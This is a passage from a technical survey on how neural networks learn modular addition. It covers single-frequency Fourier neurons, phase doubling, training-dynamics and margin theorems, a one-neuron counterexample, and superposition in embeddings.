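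*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that training a one-neuron network on the full addition table without weight decay need not produce a neuron that carries only one frequency. But the networks that solve the task have hundreds of neurons, and the counterexample gives no estimate of how many of those carry more than one.

### One frequency, two waves, many neurons

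A neuron with one frequency still combines two waves, because

cos(wa + φ) = cos φ cos(wa) − sin φ sin(wa)

At a phase of 45 degrees, the cosine and the sine contribute equally. If the phases of a cluster are spread evenly around the circle, only about a quarter of its neurons have at least 96 per cent of their variance in either the cosine or the sine. Choosing different axes for the circle would only change which neurons these are. A neuron can therefore carry a single frequency while mixing the cosine and sine waves of that frequency.

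These neurons also mix the variables of the problem. In the ideal simple neuron, the wave in a + b, which the network needs for its answer, makes up only 11 per cent of the activation's variance. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that the loss fell by 77 per cent when they removed everything from the neurons' activations except the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. Most of a typical neuron's activation is irrelevant to the answer, or even slightly harmful.

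Each frequency is also spread across many neurons. The 433 neurons in the p = 113 transformer share five frequencies, an average of 87 neurons per frequency, and the smallest group, for frequency 14, has 44. In Yip and colleagues' network, the average is 128. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the algorithm needs to be spread out. Their networks never generalized under an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and they speculate that the penalty concentrates the computation in too few neurons.

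The wave in a + b is much easier to find along a direction that combines many neurons than in a single neuron. In the p = 113 transformer, the matching wave in a + b explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance along each of the ten directions that the final matrix reads. Among the 433 sorted neurons, the directions for different frequencies draw on different neurons, so they barely overlap. If the concepts are waves in a + b, a direction spread over a cluster of neurons tracks each one, and the individual neurons are parts of that direction.

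### How the phases in a cluster combine

Yip and colleagues explain how a cluster turns its mixed neurons into a clean wave. With constant attention, a neuron with phase φ receives, up to a constant factor,

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. This held almost exactly in their network (R² above 0.99 for frequency 12). He and colleagues found the same doubling in their own network.

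A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it always boosts the same candidate most, the one for which wc is closest to −2φ. The input determines only the size of the boost. For a given difference a − b, the neuron is most active when w(a+b) equals −2φ. Because of the doubled phase, this boost is largest when the candidate is at or near the right answer.

The smallest example has p = 5, k = 1 and five neurons with phases 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. For a = 0 and b = 1, only the neurons at 0 and 288 degrees are active, each with an activation of 1.31. The output weights of the neuron at 0 degrees are largest for candidate 0, and those of the neuron at 288 degrees are largest for candidate 2. Neither favours the right answer, 1. But each gives its favourite a weight of 1 and the other's favourite a weight of −0.81, while both give candidate 1 a weight of 0.31. The total scores are:

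| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron at 0° | 1.31 | 0.40 | −1.06 | −1.06 | 0.40 |
| Neuron at 288° | −1.06 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.40 | −1.06 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

The correct answer gets the highest total score, and these five neurons add all 25 pairs correctly. He et al. describe the process as majority voting, although in this example neither active neuron scores the correct answer highest.

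With many neurons, the sum over a cluster approaches an integral over all phases. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle. To see why, write t for w(a+b)/2 + φ. The activation is then the series for ReLU(cos t) given earlier, and the output weight becomes cos(2t − w(a+b−c)). Over a full turn, the product of waves with different frequencies averages to zero, so the only term of the series that survives is the one in cos 2t. The neuron's largest component, cos t, cancels completely. Doubling the phase in the output weights selects the smaller component that ReLU created, and this is the component that contains the whole angle w(a+b) instead of half of it.

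A trained cluster has a finite number of neurons, so Yip and colleagues treat its sum as numerical integration, the method of approximating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. In the cluster for frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians (about 3 degrees) apart on average, though the gaps vary by almost that much. Over all inputs, the clusters' sums differed from the exact integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

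Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. This limit is much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but any limit below 100 per cent shows that the integral captures part of what the layer computes.

The account fits many but not all of their other networks. Of the 100 networks whose input and output frequencies always matched, 78 showed the doubled phase clearly at every key frequency, and 54 passed a rough test for evenly spread phases. The integration error was below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 clusters in these networks.

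He and colleagues tested a consequence of the same cancellation. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and in a cluster with evenly spread phases the x part cancels. Replacing ReLU with |x| after training should therefore not reduce accuracy, and the network still answered every pair correctly. Replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4.1 per cent, about chance for 23 possible answers.

The phases don't have to be regular if there are enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. In its construction, each neuron has separate random phases for a and b, and its output phase is their sum. Averaging over both phases also removes the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is a weakness of the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network can't remove the factor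 this way because it processes a and b with the same weights, which forces the two phases to be equal.

### The small second frequency

The constant-attention network nevertheless largely avoids the pizza algorithm's weak spot because of the small part of each neuron that its main frequency does not explain. Yip and colleagues found that the second-strongest frequency in a neuron's input is almost always twice the main one. It is 24 for neurons with frequency 12, and 15 for those with frequency 22, since 44 and 15 are mirror images when p = 59 (44 + 15 = 59). In the other networks, the doubling held for about 84 per cent of neurons.

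The phase of this second wave is twice the main phase plus 180 degrees. Adding the two inputs at the doubled frequency gives a wave at the full angle w(a+b), so ReLU does not have to double anything. Yip and colleagues calculate that the second wave contributes

−(π/2) cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

to the scores, up to a constant factor. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the contribution raises the right answer exactly where the main wave fails. The calculation treats the second wave as if it passed through ReLU alone, which is only approximately true in general. It is most accurate when the main wave is close to zero, and that is where the correction matters.

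A component that accounts for only a few per cent of a neuron's input can change which algorithm the network appears to use. The clock formula, which has no weak spot, explains 98 per cent of the variance of the logits, against 86 per cent for the pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues counted only the contribution from the |x| part of ReLU, the pizza formula explained more, 99 per cent against 85 per cent for the clock.

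These neurons mix two input frequencies, but they don't store two separate features. The second wave has a fixed relation to the main one, and both contribute to the same wave in a + b. The second frequencies of the four clusters, which are their main frequencies doubled, are 24, 23, 17 and 15. None of these is a key frequency of the network, so no cluster's second frequency is another cluster's main one.

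## Why training tends to give a neuron one frequency

A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency. For p = 113, there are 56 frequencies, each with an average share of 1.8 per cent. After training, a single frequency often accounts for over 90 per cent, because a neuron can contribute more to the right answer with the same amount of weight when it concentrates on one frequency.

The calculation is easiest for a neuron that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. The neuron adds its input weights for a and b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by its output weight for candidate c. Let A_k and φ_k be the amplitude and phase of frequency k in the input weights, and B_k and ψ_k those in the output weights. Averaged over all pairs, the neuron then raises the right answer above the average candidate by

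½ (A₁²B₁ cos D₁ + A₂²B₂ cos D₂ + ...), where D_k = 2φ_k − ψ_k

The angle D_k measures misalignment and is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase, as it is in trained neurons. The sum has no terms that mix two frequencies, because products of waves of different frequencies average to zero.

Each term multiplies three amplitudes, so a neuron has more effect when its weight is concentrated on one frequency. Suppose that a perfectly aligned neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies instead, with the same total squared weight. Each amplitude is then 0.71 of the single-frequency value, each term is 0.35 of the original, and the two terms together give 0.71 of the original effect. If the weight were spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, the neuron would have 13 per cent of the original effect.

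### A race between frequencies

He and colleagues show that gradient descent increases this quantity at the start of training. If all weights are very small, the network gives every candidate nearly the same probability, and reducing the cross-entropy loss (the usual penalty for assigning the right answer a low probability) is then approximately the same as increasing the average advantage of the right answer. In this phase neurons do not affect each other, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency follows its own three equations:

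dA/dt = 2AB cos D

dB/dt = A² cos D

dD/dt = −(4B + A²/B) sin D

The unit of time here absorbs a factor of p. (He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) An aligned frequency grows faster the larger it is. A frequency with D above 90 degrees shrinks at first, while its phases turn towards alignment.

Suppose a neuron has two aligned frequencies, with output amplitudes of 0.02 and 0.01 and A = √2 · B for both. The equations then reduce to dB/dt = 2B², whose solution is B(t) = B(0)/(1 − 2B(0)t).

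| Time | 0 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger frequency | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Smaller frequency | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Share of the larger one | 80% | 97.3% | 99.9% |

The larger amplitude grows so much faster than the smaller one that the smaller becomes negligible by comparison, although it never shrinks. The formula gives an infinite amplitude at time 25, but the approximation has failed by then because a real network starts to answer correctly and its gradients weaken.

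A frequency's growth depends on its starting phase as well as its size. If two frequencies both start with A = B = 0.02, one aligned and the other misaligned by 90 degrees, the misaligned one needs about 21 per cent longer to take off. Starting with both amplitudes 25 per cent larger would more than offset this delay. He and colleagues call the process a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide the result. They prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability, after a time of order log p divided by the product of p and the starting amplitude.

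The proof assumes the quadratic activation, training on all p² pairs and infinitesimally small gradient steps. In practice, training quadratic networks becomes unstable because the best-aligned neurons outgrow the others. ReLU networks train more smoothly, but their neurons' frequencies are less pure. When He and colleagues started ReLU neurons with one frequency each, small components appeared at three and five times that frequency in the input weights, and at two and three times in the output weights. They calculate that the push towards the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r². This leakage does not seem to explain the second wave that Yip and colleagues found in their constant-attention transformer, because that wave was at twice the main frequency in the input.

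### What weight decay removes

A neuron's weaker frequencies remain after one takes the lead, and they can hurt generalization when the network trains on only part of the data. He et al. trained a network (p = 23) on 75 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay. After about 2,200 steps it had memorized its training pairs, and each neuron had a leading frequency with noise at the others. The network also answered a held-out pair (a, b) correctly if (b, a) was in the training set, since it processes both inputs with the same weights, but it failed on the remaining pairs. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies while the leading ones continued to grow, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000 the training loss was so small that weight decay acted almost alone, slowly removing the remaining noise.

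*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives a threshold for this pruning in a network with separate weights for a and b. In the two-frequency example, weight decay at rate λ changes the growth equation to dB/dt = 2B² − λB, so an aligned frequency grows only if its amplitude starts above λ/2. With λ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.015, so the frequency that starts at 0.02 grows and the one that starts at 0.01 decays to zero. If no frequency in a neuron starts above the threshold, the whole neuron shrinks to zero.

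In the accompanying experiments, 10 per cent of the training examples had random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized these labels and got no test pairs right. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it memorized them but also generalized. With λ = 0.0005 it generalized and forgot them, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had high purity. Their growth came almost entirely from the correctly labelled examples.

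The derivation also explains why the competition is between Fourier waves rather than other patterns. Adding a fixed a shifts every b by the same amount around the list of residues. Waves are the patterns that keep their frequency under every such shift, so the training data separate the equations by frequency. He and colleagues start from the Fourier waves, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives them from the statistics of the data.

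### Neurons that specialize in turn

Once some neurons have grown, they affect the others by reducing the error left to correct. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes this interaction by dividing neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. Each dormant neuron's weights turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error. When a neuron has grown large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, which then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining dormant neurons then repeat the process with the error that is left.

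For modular addition, the theory covers more general inputs than a separate on/off input for each residue. The input for residue a is a fixed list of p numbers rotated by a places, and the target output is the same list rotated by a + b places. The frequencies in this list can have different strengths. In a quadratic network, the best direction for a dormant neuron is a wave at the strongest frequency still present in the error, and the neuron cannot get stuck in a worse one. A group of at least six neurons at that frequency can remove its error completely. The next group specializes in the next strongest frequency.

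An experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons followed this order. The network learned the three frequencies in the list, first 1 (strength 10), then 3 (strength 5), then 5 (strength 2.5), with a group of neurons for each. The predicted minimum wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so halving the strength makes it eight times as long if the dormant neurons are the same size.

With the usual on/off inputs, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory doesn't predict the order in which they are learned. The order depends on the random starting amplitudes and phases, as in the account of He and colleagues. The theory also assumes squared error, vanishingly small starting weights, at least 3p neurons and training on the full table. To simplify the proof, it lets a whole group of neurons become active at once. The proof that its two-step procedure converges to ordinary gradient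 flow covers only a simpler type of linear network.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, ask which weights are best at the end of training, regardless of how training reaches them. A network's margin on one pair is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all p² pairs. Larger weights scale up every score, so margins are only comparable between networks with the same total weight.

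Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, quadratic activation, no biases and at least 4(p−1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. In every network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has the same single frequency in its input and output weights, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other solutions answer all pairs correctly with neurons that mix many frequencies, but they have smaller margins.

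The proof first replaces the smallest margin by an average over all pairs and all wrong candidates, which is easier to handle because it is a sum over neurons. The best individual neuron for this average has one frequency, for the reason given at the start of the section. Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons so that every pair has the same margin and all its wrong candidates tie, which makes the smallest margin equal to the average. This is where all frequencies are needed. For any wrong candidate that is off by d,

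cos(2πd/p) + cos(4πd/p) + ... + cos(2πnd/p) = −1/2, with n = (p−1)/2

When every frequency is present at equal strength, all wrong answers get the same score. If some frequencies are missing, a few wrong answers score higher than the rest, which reduces the correct answer's margin.

Total weight is measured here by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of that length, so under this measure the average margin doesn't depend on how the weight is divided among equally good neurons. As the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the best possible solution of the penalized training problem approaches the largest margin, but nothing in this argument guarantees that gradient descent finds that solution. Morwani and colleagues did find that their quadratic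 network approached the predicted margin, and that a ReLU network with the ordinary penalty (p = 71) also learned single-frequency neurons.

The p = 113 transformer has 512 neurons, enough for the theorem, but it uses five frequencies instead of 56. The theorem therefore describes its individual neurons, at least approximately, but not the network as a whole.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to sums of k inputs. Each neuron raises the sum of its inputs to the k-th power, and the measure of total weight uses the power k + 1 instead of 3. If the network has at least 2^(2k−1)(p−1)/2 neurons, the largest margin again requires one frequency per neuron and at least one neuron for every frequency. The phases of the k input waves add up to the output phase, so when two inputs have equal phases, the output phase is twice the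 input phase, as seen earlier.

For k = 2 the required width is 4(p−1), as before, and each additional input multiplies it by four. Li and colleagues tested k = 4 and p = 47 with exactly the required width, 2,944 neurons, and trained on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. After training, almost all the power of each neuron's input weights was at a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 23 frequencies. Results were similar for three and five inputs. Fewer neurons may be enough, since Li and colleagues do not claim that their bound is the tightest.

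### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

These theorems leave open whether gradient descent always drives a neuron to one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, from August 2026, proves that it does not. The network is a single ReLU neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w, and it gives candidate c the score

ReLU(u(a) + v(b)) · w(c)

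Training uses the full addition table, cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. One neuron cannot learn addition, but its weights might still have settled into a single frequency whenever it was active on at least one input pair at the start.

In the first construction, u(0) and v(0) are both s/2, with s positive, and all other input weights are so negative that the neuron is active only on the pair (0, 0). The output weight w(0) is −g and the others are 0. The right answer for this pair is 0, and the neuron lowers its score. Gradient descent corrects the error in two ways at once: it raises w(0) relative to the other output weights, and it reduces the activation. If s now stands for the current activation and g for the current gap between w(0) and the other output weights, the quantity

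g² − p s² / (2(p−1))

stays constant. If it is positive at the start, the activation reaches zero before the gap closes. With p = 113, s = 0.2 and g = 1, the gap has narrowed only to 0.99 when this happens. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, all its gradients are zero, and its weights never change again.

Each of the three lists of weights now has one value at residue 0 and another value at all other residues. After subtracting the average, we are left with a spike at residue 0, which points downwards in the output weights. A spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts, so each has a share of

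2/(p−1)

The lowest purity a neuron can have is 50 per cent for p = 5 and 1.8 per cent for p = 113.

A dead neuron contributes nothing to the output, so its mixed weights do no harm. The appendix, which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and the paper's author revised, describes a neuron that stays active. It also starts out active only on (0, 0), but it favours the right answer. Training strengthens this response by raising u(0) and v(0), which brings the pairs (0, b) and (a, 0) to the neuron's activation threshold. Activation on those pairs would favour the wrong answer, so gradient descent lowers v(b) and u(a) just fast enough to hold them at zero. The neuron ends up memorizing one entry of the table. Its activation on (0, 0) grows without limit, while all other pairs remain at chance level. Each frequency's share again approaches 2/(p−1).

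The quadratic equations also allow perfect ties between frequencies, but almost any small difference breaks them. Here the failure persists when all the starting weights change slightly, so it has a positive probability under random Gaussian starting weights, though that probability can be tiny. Both constructions require exactly one active pair at the start, and a short calculation puts the chance of this below 1 in 10⁶³ for p = 113, but only below about 10 per cent for p = 5. Other starting points might also lead to mixed frequencies, and the proof doesn't estimate how many do.

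Very small starting weights do not prevent the failure, because the conditions under which a neuron dies depend only on the ratios between weights. But the dead region of ReLU is essential. The proofs also cover smooth activations that are exactly zero for all negative inputs, but not softplus, which is smooth but positive everywhere. For training in discrete steps, the proofs cover plain gradient descent on the full table, but not random batches or the Adam optimizer.

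### From two layers to a transformer

The theorems' conditions differ mainly in the activation and in what the proof optimizes. All the results listed here assume the full addition table.

| Result | Activation | Objective | Neurons | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | square | cross-entropy | no fixed minimum | very small |
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | square | squared error | at least 3p | very small |
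| Morwani and colleagues | square | largest margin | at least 4(p−1) | not considered |
| Li and colleagues | k-th power | largest margin | at least 2^(2k−1)(p−1)/2 | not considered |
| *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment* | ReLU | cross-entropy | 1 | one active pair |

The four positive results all use activations without a dead region, so the counterexample does not contradict them. Together, these results give reason to expect single-frequency neurons in wide two-layer networks with polynomial activations. For ReLU networks, the evidence comes more from measurements of trained neurons, and training on modular addition does not by itself guarantee that a neuron will have a single frequency.

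None of these theorems covers a transformer with attention that learns modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* analyses a simplified transformer, with linear attention and no MLP, but on a regression task. Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and found that each dimension of an attention matrix (the product of the key and query weights) combined two cosine waves of different frequencies. This finding is about attention weights, not MLP neurons, but it shows that single-frequency structure need not extend to every part of a network.

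The assumption that neurons develop separately at first also fails in a transformer, because all its neurons depend on the same trainable embedding. If a frequency disappears from the embedding, no neuron can use it. A theory of the p = 113 transformer would have to explain how the whole network ends up with five shared frequencies and how each neuron comes to use one of them.

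## Frequencies on separate planes, residues packed together

The p = 113 transformer of Nanda and colleagues is wide enough to represent all 56 circles without overlap, on perpendicular planes of two dimensions each. Six frequencies have significant size in its embedding and take up 12 dimensions, and later layers use only five of the six.

Other networks have even more unused room. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an MLP with a 128-dimensional embedding on addition modulo 59. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared a transformer with two MLPs on addition modulo 97. Rangamani's recurrent network adds modulo 113 with a 256-dimensional state.

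| Network | p | Width | Dimensions for all frequencies | Frequencies kept | Dimensions for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 128 | 112 | 6 | 12 |
| Rangamani | 113 | 256 | 112 | 6 | 12 |
| Ding and colleagues | 59 | 128 | 58 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Manir and Rupa (transformer) | 97 | 512 | 96 | 4 | 8 |

Embeddings for modular multiplication are about as small. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) measures this by counting principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variance they explain. At modulus 113, an average of 9.6 components explained 95 per cent of the embedding's variance, with a range of 7 to 13 over ten random starting points. At modulus 165, which has more residues, the average was only slightly higher, at 10.0.

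Manir and Rupa measured concentration differently, as the share of the embedding's Fourier energy (squared amplitude) in its five strongest components. The share was 98.5 per cent in the transformer, 74.7 per cent in an MLP with GELU and 75.6 per cent in one with ReLU. One of the transformer's five components is the constant, a vector that all residues share, so it cannot distinguish them. The other four components are circles.

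Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity in frequency. Their evidence is thin, because they analysed one training run per network and used different optimizers for transformers and MLPs. Their main finding is that such settings account for much of the apparent difference between architectures. The cut-off at five also lowers the score of networks that use more than five circles, so a network with seven equally strong circles and nothing else would score only 71 per cent.

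### From rank to angles

Energy shows which waves an embedding contains but not how their planes are arranged. The rank of a matrix, the number of linearly independent directions it uses, gives more information. Rangamani kept only the strongest components of each weight matrix and looked for the smallest number that preserved perfect accuracy. The embedding, the input matrix and the output matrix each needed 12, twice the number of frequencies. Removing those 12 reduced accuracy to chance. In further runs, training on 30 to 70 per cent of the pairs, the network learned six to eight frequencies, and the rank of these matrices was always twice the number of frequencies. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next needed 32 components, perhaps because it must also transmit combinations of waves in a and b.

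The waves are linearly independent as functions of the residue. If an embedding built from six frequencies has rank 12, the 12 directions that carry the waves must therefore be linearly independent too. A linear map can then separate all 12 waves exactly, which rules out the strong form of superposition for the waves.

A joint rank of four does not show that the planes are perpendicular, since two planes only 10 degrees apart also have it. But smaller angles require larger weights. To read one wave without picking up another at an angle θ to it, a layer needs weights whose squared length is 1/sin²θ times what it would be at 90 degrees. That is 2.5 per cent more at 81 degrees, 33 per cent more at 60 degrees and 33 times as much at 10 degrees. Weight decay therefore strongly penalises nearly parallel directions but hardly penalises those slightly off perpendicular.

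Rangamani's components also provide indirect evidence about the angles between the planes. They come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components that each pair a pattern over the residues with a direction in the layer. The patterns are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the directions. Waves of different frequencies are also perpendicular patterns, so if every component contains just one frequency, the planes in the layer are perpendicular. The output matrix comes close to meeting this condition, as its 12 components form six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency.

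The embedding's strongest component, however, combines frequencies 47 and 29, with about 30 per cent of the energy of its main terms at frequency 29. The two planes may overlap substantially, but a slight overlap can produce the same mixture if the two waves are almost equally strong. In a simplified case with one direction from each plane, an angle of 87 degrees is enough to produce the observed mixture if the squared lengths differ by 5 per cent. If one squared length is twice the other, the angle has to be about 36 degrees. Rangamani reports neither the lengths nor the angles.

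Ding and colleagues compared the principal components of their embedding with its Fourier components. Only ten principal components had significant size, and plotting these in pairs gave roughly the same circles as the Fourier transform. By the same reasoning as for the output matrix, the five planes should be close to perpendicular, though Ding and colleagues call the match between the circles loose. In the MLP of the p = 113 transformer, the directions for different frequencies barely overlap because they draw on mostly different neurons.

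A direct test would measure the smallest angle between any direction in one frequency's plane and any direction in another's. None of these three studies reports this angle. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines the geometry of the p = 113 transformer, but it measures distortion in the map for each key frequency, not the angle between two planes.

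Such a test would need a baseline. Two random planes in 128 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with the smallest angle between them typically about 81 degrees, so large angles in a wide network would not show that training had separated the circles. In 16 dimensions, the smallest angle is typically about 65 degrees, so the test would be more informative in a narrow network.

### How frequencies compete

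A random embedding contains all frequencies at roughly equal strength, so training has to eliminate most of them. Ding and colleagues tracked this process in their p = 59 network by measuring each frequency's *signal*, the squared length of its Fourier coefficient in the embedding. Three to five of the 29 frequencies remained, while the circles of the others shrank towards their centres.

Weight decay causes the elimination. When Ding and colleagues trained without it, all frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased it from zero, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell.

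A frequency is more likely to survive training if its initial signal is strong. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP's starting weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. They then changed the initial signal of one frequency and left the rest alone. That frequency survived almost every time when its signal was much stronger than average, but rarely when it was much weaker. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it rules out the possibility that some frequencies survive because they are more useful than others.

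Frequencies whose signals shrank least during the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier using both the initial signal and its early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If the sample included every frequency, that is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that all of them die would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time.

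This competition resembles the one inside a single neuron, where the frequency with the largest amplitude and best-aligned phase becomes dominant, except that here the frequencies compete for a place in an embedding that every neuron shares. He and colleagues' network has no shared embedding, so different neurons could learn different frequencies, and all 11 remained.

The circles also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from their network, it could not add. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. They also tried to make networks learn fewer circles by deleting frequencies from the embedding before training:

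- Starting with only the frequency that had been strongest in an earlier run, the network revived others from zero and ended up with four circles.
- Starting with the two strongest, it kept to those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷.
- Starting with one or two random frequencies, it ended up with at least three circles.

Two circles can therefore be enough, but only certain pairs work. None of these experiments produced a network with only one circle.

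Ding and colleagues modeled the interactions with a linear differential equation in which each signal's rate of change is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the signals. The equation reproduced the first 1,000 training steps almost perfectly. A version with most of the weights set to zero did nearly as well, which suggests that most pairs of circles have little effect on each other. Among the remaining pairs, some circles helped each other grow and others held each other back. Because the weights are fitted to each run, the equation summarizes that run but does not explain why a particular pair competes.

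Circles can compete even if their planes are perpendicular, because they all reduce the same loss. Once a few circles have raised the right answer's logit well above the others, another circle can reduce the loss only slightly, and weight decay shrinks it.

### What a narrow network does

More circles also survived in wider embeddings when Ding and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 128 dimensions. They interpret dimensions as a resource the circles compete for, much as species compete for food.

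This experiment cannot show that a narrow network drops frequencies because they do not fit. Even 16 dimensions have room for eight perpendicular circles, and the networks kept only three to five at full width, so the number of circles fell while there was still room for all of them.

Another possible explanation, which Ding and colleagues did not test, is chance variation in the starting embedding. In a random embedding with d dimensions, the frequencies' initial signals typically differ from their average by about 1/√d of that average, which is 25 per cent for 16 dimensions and 9 per cent for 128. The strongest frequencies therefore start further above the rest in a narrow embedding, and fewer of the others may remain after training.

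The 100-dimensional network of Prieto and colleagues has the same limitation as a test, because its circles also left most of the width unused.

Neither experiment shows whether a network with too little room drops frequencies or lets them overlap. Four dimensions would be a better test, because they hold only two perpendicular circles and the networks usually use three or more. A network could then keep just two, as it did when it started with the strongest pair, or fit a third into the same space by letting the circles overlap. With only two dimensions, it could learn either a single circle or overlapping ones. Measuring the angles between the planes would show which happened. The toy model of superposition drops features that are always active and do not fit, so dropping is more likely, but none of these studies trained such a network on modular addition and measured the overlap.

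### One pentagon, two lists

Everything so far has treated the waves as the features. The picture changes if the features are the residues themselves.

Take p = 5 with one circle at frequency 1. The embedding h of residue a is a point in the plane, and we can write it in two ways:

h = cos(2πa/5) e₁ + sin(2πa/5) e₂

h = [a=0] v₀ + [a=1] v₁ + [a=2] v₂ + [a=3] v₃ + [a=4] v₄

Here e₁ and e₂ are the axes of the plane, v₀ to v₄ are the corners of a regular pentagon, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Both lines describe the same vector. The top line has two features on two perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition. The bottom line has five features on five overlapping directions, which form the same pentagon as in the toy model.

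A decoder can also recover the residues, which is the other condition for superposition. The ReLU decoder for the pentagon fails only when two features are active together. Each token represents only one residue, so the decoder is exact on every input.

The residues meet the toy model's premises, but the waves do not, because the waves are active on almost every input. For p = 113, the feature "the input is 17" is on for one residue in 113 and has a kurtosis of 111, far above the threshold of 3. The embedding therefore looks like a strong case for superposition only if we list the residues as its features.

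With K circles of equal strength, the overlap between residues a and b is the sum over the K frequencies of

cos(2πk(a−b)/p)

The dot product of two residue vectors depends only on the difference between the residues and equals K, the number of key frequencies, when the residues are the same. In the p = 113 transformer, the five key frequencies put 113 residue directions into ten dimensions, or 11.3 features per dimension, compared with 2.5 for the pentagon.

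In this arrangement, all ten waves have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other, so the residue directions spread equally along all ten axes. Once the directions are scaled to length 1, this equal spread gives the smallest possible total squared overlap, d(d − m)/m, where d = 113 is the number of residues and m = 10 is the number of axes. The trained circles are not exactly equal in strength, so the real embedding can only come close to this minimum.

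A linear decoder gets very little out of this packing. The feature "the input is 17" is a spike at one residue, and a spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts. An embedding that has kept K of the (p−1)/2 frequencies therefore lets a linear decoder reach

R² = 2K/(p−1)

This is 1/2 for the pentagon and 0.09 for the five circles at p = 113. A linear decoder can recover ten waves perfectly from the same vectors but can barely recover the 113 residues.

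### What extra circles buy

The overlap between residues also determines the network's margin for error. On the input (a, b), the score of candidate c is the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over the key frequencies k. This sum equals the overlap between the residue directions for a+b and c, so a wrong answer's score is the interference between its direction and the right answer's.

The table shows how the margin grows as we add the transformer's key frequencies one at a time. The values are calculated from the cosine formula with equal weights, not measured in the trained network.

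| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Gap | Difference from the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 8 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 55 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 | 16 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 16 |

Adding a frequency helps most when it separates the closest pair. Frequency 42 adds little because it gives the candidate at a difference of 16 a score of 0.94, nearly as much as the right answer. Frequency 52 gives the same candidate a score of −0.65 and more than triples the gap.

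The trained network doesn't weight its frequencies equally. Nanda and colleagues' measurements imply that frequencies 42 and 52 each contribute about one and a half times as much to the scores as each of the other three. With those weights, the highest-scoring wrong answer differs from the correct one by 22 instead of 16, and the gap between their scores is about 51 per cent of the maximum score instead of 48.

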